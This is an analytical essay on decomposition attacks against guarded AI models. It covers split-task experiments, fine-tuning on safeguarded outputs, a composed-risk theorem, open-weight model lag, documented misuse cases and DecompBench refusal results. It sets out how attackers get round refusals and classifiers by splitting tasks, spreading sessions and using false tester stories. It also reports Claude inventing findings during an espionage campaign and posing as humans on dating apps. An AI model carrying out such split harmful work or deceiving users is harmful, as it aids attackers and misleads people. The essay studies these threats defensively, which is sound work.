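Russinovich and colleagues compared the records of Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer on one BountyBench task. Gemma first examined the files and the grading condition on its own. It then consulted the guarded model three times, each time about the problem blocking it, and tested the answer before continuing. It succeeded with both guarded models. Muse-Glimmer consulted Opus 18, 21 and 27 times in its three attempts and failed them all. It repeatedly asked Opus to read files that only Muse-Glimmer could open and requested information it already had. Opus explicitly refused 19 of the 66 requests,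 and its responses to the other 47 didn't help either.

The weaker model has to notice what is missing, ask for it in a question that makes sense without the rest of the task, judge whether the answer is right, and fit it into the work. The newspaper tip, for example, is useless if the weaker model leaves the old firm's name in the fourth paragraph, however good the article about the old merger is. In the 2024 code experiment, the pair could succeed only when the weaker model added the flaw without breaking the program. Better answers from the guarded model don't prevent these failures, although a stronger guarded model may leave the weaker one less to do.

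### Small candidate sets and added refusals

Gemma's 78% success rate comes from only nine tasks, of which it completed seven. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual way of calculating error margins works poorly on small tests, and found in simulations that the Wilson interval remains reliable. The 95% Wilson interval is 45% to 94% for seven out of nine, 33% to 79% for eight out of 14, and 21% to 94% for the two out of three on BountyBench. These intervals are too wide to rank the guarded models or predict how often the attack would work on other tasks.

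The comparison between the two Gemmas is more reliable because it uses the same tasks for both. If they had been equally good at using GPT-5.5's help, the chance of all eight differences favouring the same model would have been less than 1%.

Selecting tasks that the local model failed can also overstate how much the guarded model helps. Suppose a local model solves a task in one attempt out of five. It will fail three attempts in a row about half the time, which makes the task a candidate. Given three more attempts, it will solve the task about half the time without help, but that success would count as the guarded model's contribution. Rerunning the local model alone on the candidate tasks would show how often this happens. The low scores elsewhere in the table suggest that it is uncommon, because the other local models got the same second chance and mostly failed. It could still account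 for one or two of Gemma's successes.

The attack got around refusals that the researchers had added with a policy prompt. With only the providers' own safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 25. All the candidate tasks come from these solved ones, so an attacker with ordinary access could have submitted them whole. The same objection applies to tests that use WMDP questions, which most guarded models will answer.

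Russinovich and colleagues describe the prompt as a measuring instrument. Measuring how much of a model's ability can be extracted in pieces requires tasks that the model can do but refuses to do whole. In the first setting, if the provider blocks a task, the test can't show whether the model is able to do it. The researchers also consider the test conservative because the prompt was stricter than the usual rules and applied to the consultations too. The prompt included an instruction for the guarded model to consider its help across the whole conversation, but this made little difference because every consultation was a new conversation.

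That seems a fair defence of the experiment as a study of how the attack works. The experiment is weaker evidence about deployed safeguards, because a trained refusal or a guard classifier may treat the pieces differently than a prompt does. In a biology test in the same paper, the providers' own safeguards blocked most direct requests, but the test scores the quality of written answers, not whether what they describe works.

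### Training the unrestricted model on harmless answers

In all these experiments the attacker needs the guarded model while working on the harmful task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, removed that requirement. They collected a guarded model's answers to thousands of harmless questions in a subject close to the harmful one, and trained an unrestricted model on them. The unrestricted model then attempted the harmful tasks alone. The attacker doesn't have to split a particular task or join the answers afterwards. What the unrestricted model learned is stored in its weights, so the provider can't withdraw it by closing the attacker's account.

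The harmful tasks were eight requests for help with chemical weapons. A separate model graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers, a method that the researchers checked against human experts. They report the results as performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*m*(*F*) − *m*(*W*)) / (*m*(*S*) − *m*(*W*))

Here *m* is the score, *W* is the weaker model before training, *F* is the same model after training, and *S* is the strong model without its safeguards. Suppose an editor marks newspaper tips out of ten. If the weaker model's tips score 3 before training and 5 after, and the strong model's would score 8 without its safeguards, then training has recovered (5 − 3) / (8 − 3), or 40%, of the gap. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 for the reverse case, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's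 labels.

Training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 38.8% of the gap in scores between the two models, averaged over the eight tasks. The smallest of the four open models recovered 24.7%. These percentages are not task success rates. A model could recover the entire gap and still give instructions that fail, if the strong model's instructions also fail.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained the open models on their own answers and, separately, on chemistry textbooks. Neither helped much, and in some cases the score fell. The gain therefore depended on the guarded model, not just on extra training. But the textbooks only went up to undergraduate level, so the comparison doesn't show how much an attacker could gain from the research literature.

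Answers from more distant subjects helped Llama far less. It recovered 34% of the gap with answers from the harmless subject closest to the target, 17% with biology, and between 7% and 11% with more distant branches of chemistry. This also helps rule out that Llama had merely picked up Claude's style, since the answers in the distant subjects were similar in length and format. The result is mildly encouraging for defenders, because restricting a narrow area of knowledge might be enough. But that area includes ordinary science that many people have good reason to ask about.

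In a test on a guarded version of Claude, the classifiers blocked 99.92% of the original harmless chemistry questions, which would make the system useless to an honest chemist. A different set of harmless questions still got through, and the answers recovered 49% of the gap, about as much as answers from a comparable model without the classifiers.

Safeguards did reduce the gain in another comparison. Training on openly harmful answers recovered 51% of the gap, while training on harmless answers from the same model recovered 34%, so an attacker limited to harmless answers lost about a third of the benefit. Harmless answers from Claude Opus 4, a newer guarded model, more than made up for this loss, recovering 71% with the same Llama model. The gap was still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Llama was approaching the level of that older model rather than Opus 4. On one of the eight tasks,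 Llama did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovering about 180% of the gap.

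## Whether better models give more help in pieces

In the training experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, an unrestricted model learned more from a newer Claude model's harmless answers than from an older one's. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* gives a general reason to expect this, supported by a theorem and two experiments. A better model answers permitted questions more completely, so the joined answers come closer to what the model's training data could support. Even if this argument is right, an attacker gains only while guarded models remain more capable than the models anyone can download.

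### Composed risk and excess loss

Suppose a dangerous procedure appears nowhere in a model's training data, but the facts it relies on are scattered across many pages. A perfect learner, with unlimited data of the same kind and unlimited capacity, would answer a question about any of these facts exactly as the data justify. The paper calls the distribution of this learner's answers the reference distribution, *P*\*.

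A real model of size *n* has its own distribution, *P*ₙ. Its loss on an answer *x* to a question *q* is −log *P*ₙ(*x* | *q*), which is small if the model gave that answer a high probability. Even the perfect learner has some loss, because most questions have several good answers. The excess loss is what remains after subtracting it:

Δₙ = E[−log *P*ₙ(*x* | *q*)] − E[−log *P*\*(*x* | *q*)]

Both averages are over permitted questions and over answers drawn from the reference distribution. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The paper assumes that excess loss does not rise as models grow.

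The attacker asks *k* permitted questions in separate conversations and joins the answers by some fixed method. The composed risk *R*(*n*) is the probability that the result is a forbidden output. The reference risk *R*\* is the same probability when the perfect learner supplies the answers. The theorem is

|*R*(*n*) − *R*\*| ≤ √(½ (Δ⁽¹⁾ + … + Δ⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where Δ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the excess loss on the *i*th question. The proof is short. Excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because the answers come from separate conversations, their divergences add up, and joining the answers can't increase the total. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total into a limit on how much the probability of any outcome can differ.

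Suppose the company in the takeover example had trained its assistant on internal files. The employee asks the assistant the three questions about travel, lawyers and accounting, and each answer is either telling or vague. The employee names Birch only if all three answers are telling. The table compares three possible assistants with one that learned the files perfectly.

| Assistant | Chance of a telling answer | Composed risk | Distance from reference risk | Limit from the theorem |
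|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect learner | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Better | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Overconfident | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The better assistant is riskier than the weak one, which fits the paper's argument. But the overconfident assistant is riskier than the perfect learner, and making it a more accurate predictor would lower the risk. The theorem limits how far an assistant's risk can be above or below the reference risk. If the files contained nothing about a takeover, the reference risk would be close to zero, and the risk from better assistants would approach zero. The paper acknowledges that risk need not rise with scale.

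### Loss per answer and loss per token

With five answers and an excess loss of 0.02 nats on each, the composed risk can differ from the reference risk by at most √(½ × 0.1), or about 0.22. If the reference risk were 0.6, the composed risk would be between 0.38 and 0.82.

These figures are for whole answers, which is how the paper defines loss. Researchers usually report loss per token (a word or part of one). An excess of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token answer, and five such answers give a limit of √(½ × 25), or 3.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out. The excess loss would have to be below 0.0008 nats per token to bring the limit under 1. With answers of only 60 tokens each and an excess of 0.01 nats per token, the limit is still 1.2.

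Nobody can measure excess loss directly, because the perfect learner is an idealisation. The theorem therefore proves that composed risk converges on the reference risk as a model nears perfection, but not that any existing model is close enough for the limit to matter, or that each improvement along the way adds risk.

Recent data support the assumption that loss falls. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. The test text, drawn from OpenAI's own code, stayed the same, so excess loss on it fell by the same amounts.

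But attackers use models that have been trained further after pretraining. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave harmlessly. This later training can move a model away from the reference distribution by teaching it to withhold answers the data would support, or by giving it practice at solving problems, which may produce better answers than the data contain. The reference risk is therefore not an upper limit on what a deployed model can contribute.

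### Instructions the model never read

One of the paper's experiments tests whether larger models are better at recovering information that appears in their training data only as scattered facts. The researchers took 100 instructions from the how-to website WikiHow and had a language model break each into separate facts. They added the facts to ordinary web text but left out the instructions. For a guide to descaling a kettle, the text might contain, in different places, the facts that vinegar dissolves limescale, that it needs an hour and that the kettle then needs two rinses.

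They then trained small models of five widths, from 32 to 512, on this text. Width is the number of values a model uses to represent each token. Wider models had a lower loss on the withheld instructions.

Wider models also predict English better in general, so the result needs a control, and the paper describes its control in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the control is a second set of 100 instructions whose facts were also in the training text. Models did better on the first set than on the second, and the gap grew with width. That would be weak evidence, because the models had seen the facts for both sets and the first may contain easier prose. In the appendix, the researchers trained one group of models on facts from the first set and another on facts from the second, then tested both on the first set's instructions. This is a much better control, since only one group had seen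 the relevant facts. If the appendix is right, the growing gap between the groups shows that wider models make more use of scattered facts.

The experiment tests only part of the argument. A single model recombined the facts, and nobody asked these models separate questions or joined their answers. The facts were also unusually complete, because the splitting prompt required every important number, quantity and ordering.

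The scores don't translate into a chance of producing the instructions either. The paper proves that composed risk is at least *e*^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the total loss on one particular forbidden text, but the experiment reports loss per token. For a 100-token instruction with a loss of 2 nats per token, ℓ is 200, so the bound is *e*^(−200), or about 10^(−87).

### Six hundred harmful goals

The other experiment uses finished models and real harmful goals, 50 from each of twelve areas. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that doesn't refuse requests splits each goal into five questions and later joins the answers. Only the model that answers the questions changes. Four language models then compare two joined results for the same goal and choose the one that gives more practical help. A result wins if at least three of them choose it.

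Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models generally beat smaller ones. Four judges also scored each result separately, from 0 to 1, for how convincing and specific it was. The table gives the average scores and the share of questions each model refused outright.

| Answering model | Score | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.96 | 1.2% |
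| Gemma 3 1B | 0.91 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.95 | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.98 | 1.8% |

Most of the gain comes from moving beyond the smallest models. Increasing Gemma's size from 12 to 27 billion parameters hardly changed the score. The rating scale's upper limit may partly explain this, since every judge gave the maximum score in more than two thirds of cases.

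DeepSeek-Chat is much larger than the Qwen3 and Gemma models, yet in the direct comparisons it ranked below all of them except the smallest in each family. The researchers attribute this to its outright refusals, which leave the joining model with less material. This explanation is plausible, and comparing the models only on goals where DeepSeek-Chat refused nothing would test it. But refusals can't fully explain the rankings, because the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models refused more often than the smaller ones and still gave more help. GPT-5.2 scored highest despite partly refusing about a fifth of the questions.

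All four judges chose the same winner for 75% of goals when Qwen3 32B was compared with the 0.6B model, but for only 21% when it was compared with GPT-5.2. Their agreement in the second comparison was barely better than chance, so the order of the strongest models is uncertain. No human experts checked whether the results would work.

More basically, the experiment doesn't measure uplift. The attacker already has a 14-billion-parameter model and has no reason to consult one with 0.6 billion, yet answers from the smaller model still scored 0.85. Having the 14-billion-parameter model answer its own questions would show how much the others add. The paper also doesn't compare decomposition with asking for the whole task directly. It gives reasonable evidence that answers from very small models are less useful than answers from larger ones, but little evidence of how much an attacker gains from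 the best guarded model.

### The lead over open-weight models

The theorem suggests that uplift could shrink as models improve. If a guarded model and an open-weight model learn from similar text, both should approach the same reference risk. If each is within 0.1 of it, they can't be more than 0.2 apart. An attacker would then gain little by sending the questions to the guarded model, however good its answers were.

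The possible gain therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) does this for overall ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the research group Epoch AI keeps a record of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates public tests from private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

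| Ability tested | Source | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Overall | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Overall | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Various, public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Various, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
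| Cybersecurity | AISI | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The overall lag doesn't seem to be shrinking. Raschka puts it at 71 days when Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, and at 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. The current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line that reached zero on that date, when the lag was actually 93 days.

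In cybersecurity, AISI's figures show the gap narrowing between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's later estimate uses a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If models are improving faster than before, as OpenAI's loss figures suggest, a three-month lead is a larger difference in ability now than it was in 2024. The longer lag on private tests also matters, because developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, and an attacker's task is probably more like a private test.

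Many attackers can't run the largest open-weight models privately. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, so an attacker limited to such hardware may be up to a year behind. Russinovich and colleagues used local models of roughly this size in their tests, with 12 to 31 billion parameters.

Attackers already don't need a guarded model for some serious tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this open-weight model can build complete software exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) independently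 found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by task length and concludes that either kind can handle tasks of under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its estimate that open models lag by 4.4 months is close to Epoch AI's. There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier version, was a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cybersecurity tasks and refused none of the risky ones.

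The guarded model's lead should matter most on long, difficult tasks, but those tasks may also be the hardest to do in pieces. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A guarded model could supply a missing skill in a few separate answers. Supplying the ability to plan would be much harder, because the weaker model would still have to keep track of the whole task.

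## Recorded misuse that was split into ordinary requests

The attacks described so far were all experiments. Brown and colleagues write that decomposition is already common in practice, and give two examples, a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas and a fraudulent job application scheme. *Hidden in Plain Sight* adds an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. The first-hand reports only partly support treating these cases as decomposition.

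The table compares these three cases and four others with the definition of a decomposition attack. The last column covers whether the model gave the person something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The answers are the best the published evidence allows.

| Case | Reported | Each request harmless? | Whole task refused? | Help that was hard to get elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | January 2025 | no | probably | probably not |
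| Job-application fraud | June 2025 | mostly | unclear | probably little |
| Malware from building blocks | October 2025 | mostly | yes | probably only saved time |
| Espionage campaign | November 2025 | only if a false story was true | probably | yes, labour |
| Spying tools, Iran | September 2026 | partly | usually | unclear |
| Guided rockets, Yemen | September 2026 | partly | probably | yes, labour |
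| Military procurement, Russia | September 2026 | mostly | unclear | clerical labour |

### The Las Vegas explosion

On New Year's Day 2025, a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before it blew up. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. According to Fortune (2025), he looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues quote these questions to show how a person can get help with an attack without asking how to build a bomb.

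But police also released slides with other questions, and a report in the AI Incident Database describes some that were openly about explosives and how to detonate them. He doesn't seem to have been hiding his purpose from the model, and the reports don't mention any refusal that might have led him to break up a larger request. Anyone planning something asks several questions about it, so asking several questions isn't enough to make this a decomposition attack.

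He probably gained little. In a statement quoted in another report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, and Fortune (2025) later noted that the public knew roughly what he had asked but not what ChatGPT had answered. Still, he could have looked up fireworks law with any search engine, though the chatbot may have saved him some time.

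### The fraudulent job applications

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes people who seemed to be applying for remote IT jobs under false identities, a pattern that resembled schemes linked to North Korea. The organisers used ChatGPT to write résumés tailored to particular job descriptions, and to write messages recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops. Other users, possibly contractors, asked for help with application questions, coding assignments and live interviews.

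Honest applicants make many of the same requests. Brown and colleagues describe the scheme as a single task, getting a job under a fake identity, that the attackers split up instead of requesting directly. But applying for a job already involves separate tasks, and OpenAI doesn't report that anyone split up the work to avoid a refusal. Some requests also weren't harmless, such as those for help making a company laptop appear to be in the right country and getting around its security software.

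OpenAI couldn't tell whether the applications succeeded. A weaker unrestricted model can write a passable résumé, so ChatGPT probably helped mainly with speed and volume. The applicants also exposed the whole operation to OpenAI by using ChatGPT at every stage. An attacker who gets every piece from one provider gives that provider a view of the whole attack, even if the pieces are spread across separate conversations.

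### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Its system used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks, which other instances of Claude carried out. Anthropic writes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

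The operators also lied to Claude, claiming to work for real cybersecurity firms and to be testing clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Scanning a company's network and trying out passwords is normal work for a tester who has the company's permission, but a crime for anyone else. Most of the requests could not have looked harmless without the false story, whereas the employee in the takeover example could learn about Oslo without lying.

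Other details in Anthropic's account make the splitting seem even less important. Claude kept track of operations over several days and wrote documentation that covered every phase, including the stolen credentials. An instance that wrote such a document must have had information about much of the attack. Claude also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which is hard to mistake for harmless work even without seeing the rest of the attack. Splitting may have kept some instances from recognising what they were part of, but the false story probably accounts for much of Claude's compliance. Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects, which could be done by giving a model the same tasks with and without the story.

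Anthropic does not report that Claude refused a direct request, but it says the operators "had to convince" Claude, which suggests that a direct request would have failed.

The model's contribution is clearer here than in the other 2025 cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. The group gained labour more than knowledge, since it relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic had no way to compare the campaign with what the same group could have done using its own staff or an open-weight model, so the size of the uplift is unknown.

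### Building blocks for malware

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a less famous case that fits the definition better. It involved users who appeared to be Russian-speaking criminals developing malware. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malicious content but gave them separate building blocks of code. OpenAI thinks they probably assembled these into malware elsewhere, though it couldn't observe what they did outside its platform.

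OpenAI describes these outputs as not inherently malicious. Some are borderline, such as code that reads the passwords saved in a browser, which a legitimate password manager may also need to do.

OpenAI also found no evidence that the criminals gained any capability they couldn't have obtained from public sources. But a model can help without adding a new capability, by saving time. A program that takes a month to write from public manuals might take a week with ChatGPT. The criminals presumably found the help useful, since they kept returning to the same code across conversations.

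OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text or modifying some code, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. It also describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts, each of which seemed to stick to one kind of work, such as browser extensions or server configuration. This could be deliberate splitting, or just a team in which everyone has their own job.

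Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes an earlier case in which malware developers made small improvements to their program in one-off sessions, which suggests that they split the task over time.

### Later cases

By 2026 the evidence of deliberate splitting was stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran split the projects into individually benign web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

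This is the closest any of these reports comes to comparing whole and split requests from the same attacker, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the pieces. Its wording also implies that Claude should have refused some of these requests. The finished tools included fake login pages that sent victims' passwords to the user, and a better filter on single requests might have caught the request for such a page.

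Anthropic found split requests in all four of its cases of weapons development. In the most detailed case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group concealed what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full intent. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

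The group already had hardware and an open-source autopilot to build on, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. That was substantial help, although Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

In another case, a Russian buyer of goods with military uses had Claude find suppliers, draft requests for prices and prepare tender documents. Anthropic says these requests seemed mundane individually, which made the activity hard to identify. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that explicitly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls, and those briefings should have raised an alarm on their own.

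Harm can be undetectable within a conversation even when nobody has split up a task. One company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as some 4,700 different people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible inside any exchange. Claude lacked the information that the app advertised its members as human. Each conversation deceived its user on its own, so the company didn't have to combine answers from separate conversations.

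Some misuse involves no concealment from the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns whose operators mostly asked directly for the comments and cartoons they wanted to post.

### What providers can and cannot see

A provider can examine the requests sent to its own models and the accounts that send them, but it can't see what users do with the answers or what they ask other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a Chinese researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The two may have divided the work like the pairs of models in the experiments, but Anthropic could examine only Claude's share. Some services also keep no record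 of their customers' conversations, which leaves a provider with little to investigate later.

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Schneier (2025) expected threat reports to reveal misuse only for a short time, because attackers would be running models locally by the following year. Not all of them had switched by 2026, when Anthropic was still catching state-backed groups using Claude, but its reports don't cover the attackers who did.

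The known cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic drew one analysis from 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which its automated safeguards or investigators had noticed. A well-split attack gives them very little to notice. Most of the attackers described above gave themselves away. Several made openly malicious requests as well as ordinary ones, the malware developers posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel, and the espionage group kept up its attack until its persistence triggered detection. An employee who asks the company assistant which firm the company is buying, is refused, and then asks about Oslo leaves a trail that someone who asks only about Oslo does not.

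Uneven detection can badly distort the counts in misuse reports. Suppose a provider catches half of the attackers who also make openly malicious requests, but only one in a hundred of those who make none. If it reports nine attackers from the first group and one from the second, the true numbers would be about 18 and 100. The estimate of 100 depends on the assumed detection rate. It would be 2 if the provider caught half of the second group, and 1,000 if it caught one in a thousand.

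Threat reports are also selective in the other direction, since Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable, not as typical misuse. Brown and colleagues may be right that decomposition attacks are common, but a count of published cases can't show whether they are.

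## Why refusal rates on single prompts miss the attack

Refusal rates on lists of harmful prompts don't measure how well a model resists decomposition attacks, because an attacker who splits a task well never sends a prompt that would belong on such a list. Misuse reports can't show how many of these attacks go unnoticed.

### What a filter can tell from one piece

Suppose 1,000 people ask the company assistant this month where the finance director is travelling. One is the employee looking for the takeover target, and the other 999 want to arrange meetings. A filter that judges only the question cannot distinguish the employee from the rest, however intelligent it is, because they all ask the same thing. If it blocks a random 10% of them, it has a 10% chance of stopping the employee and turns away about 100 colleagues.

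*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* measures how well a safeguard separates attacks from innocent use by dividing the share of attack pieces it blocks by the share of innocent requests for the same thing it blocks. This ratio is 1 for a filter that judges each request alone if attackers and innocent users send the same requests. Such a filter can still stop attacks, but only by refusing innocent people equally often. To test safeguards under this condition, the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions as the attack pieces. They then rotated which requests counted as part of an attack, so that no filter could succeed by learning the attacker's wording.

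A filter could prevent leaks by allowing only replies from a list approved in advance, an option Glukhov and colleagues considered in 2023. For example, a company could limit its assistant to giving opening hours and the canteen menu. The assistant would then leak nothing about a takeover, but people would have little reason to use it.

The argument depends on innocent users making the same requests as attackers. That is plausible for a question about someone's travel plans, but less so for a narrow technical one. If the requests are unusual, a filter may be able to flag them.

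### How refusals add up over several pieces

If a model refuses each piece independently with probability *p*, it answers all *n* pieces of an attack with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For six pieces and a 4% chance of refusing each one, that is 0.96⁶, or about 78%. The table also shows the probability when the attacker can retry each refused piece once.

| Chance of refusing a piece | All six pass at the first attempt | All six pass with one retry each |
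|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 4% | 78% | 99% |
| 11% | 50% | 93% |
| 54% | 1% | 13% |

The first column is also the refusal rate for innocent users who make the same requests. Stopping half of the attacks at the first attempt means refusing 11% of these users' requests, and stopping 99% of the attacks means refusing more than half of their requests.

Real refusals are unlikely to be independent. They probably cluster in tasks whose pieces all look somewhat suspicious, so more of the other tasks get through. With an average refusal rate of 4%, the share of six-piece attacks that meet no refusal could be from 76% to 96%. A model that has refused a piece once is more likely to refuse it again, so the last column is probably too high. But a second attempt can still help the attacker. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on versions of a task that differ in apparent intent, found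 that models can behave differently after minor paraphrasing. Some seemed safe on average but were inconsistent across versions of the same task.

### Agent tasks given whole and in pieces

DecompBench, the benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measures how far refusal rates fall when a task is split into smaller requests. Its 253 tasks use databases, code repositories, messaging and cloud storage, and include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav designed the tasks to be divisible. They gave seven agents every task both whole and split, and cleared the conversation after each smaller request, so that only the agent's changes to files and databases carried over. A task counts as completed if the result passes every check. About three quarters of the checks are fixed rules that don't need a language model to judge the result.

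All figures in the table are percentages of tasks. A task given in pieces counts as refused if the agent refused any piece.

| Agent | Refused whole | Refused in pieces | Completed whole | Completed in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
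| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

GPT-5, for example, refused 93% of the whole tasks but completed 64% of them when they were split into pieces. The refusal rate per piece is lower than the table's per-task rate, which counts a task as refused if the model refuses any piece. If each task had six pieces and refusals were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6% per task would mean about 3% per piece, and GLM-5.3's 5.5% about 1%.

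Guard classifiers also flagged few of the pieces. The three that the researchers tried labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the 1,522 pieces harmless. On a sample of 150 pieces, their labels matched one person's 95% to 99% of the time, which suggests that the person also considered at least nine in ten of them harmless. This agreement is weak evidence of the classifiers' skill, because a classifier that labelled everything harmless would also have matched that person's labels nearly every time.

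Execution errors, such as malformed commands, made up 68% to 97% of failures on the split tasks, depending on the agent, and refusals made up the rest. An agent that made fewer of these errors could therefore complete more of the harmful tasks even if it refused just as often.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. Refusals probably contributed, since every task with a refused piece failed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 11 percentage points more of the split tasks than GPT-5-mini and completed 20 points fewer, so refusals could explain about half of that difference. Refusals could explain about a third of the difference between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5.

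Splitting raised completion rates both by avoiding refusals and by making the tasks easier to carry out. The second effect is clearest in Qwen3-Coder-30B, which refused only 24% of the whole tasks. If it had attempted those too and succeeded as often as on the rest, it would have completed about 21% of all tasks. It completed 32% when the tasks were split, so about two thirds of its gain seems to have come from the easier steps.

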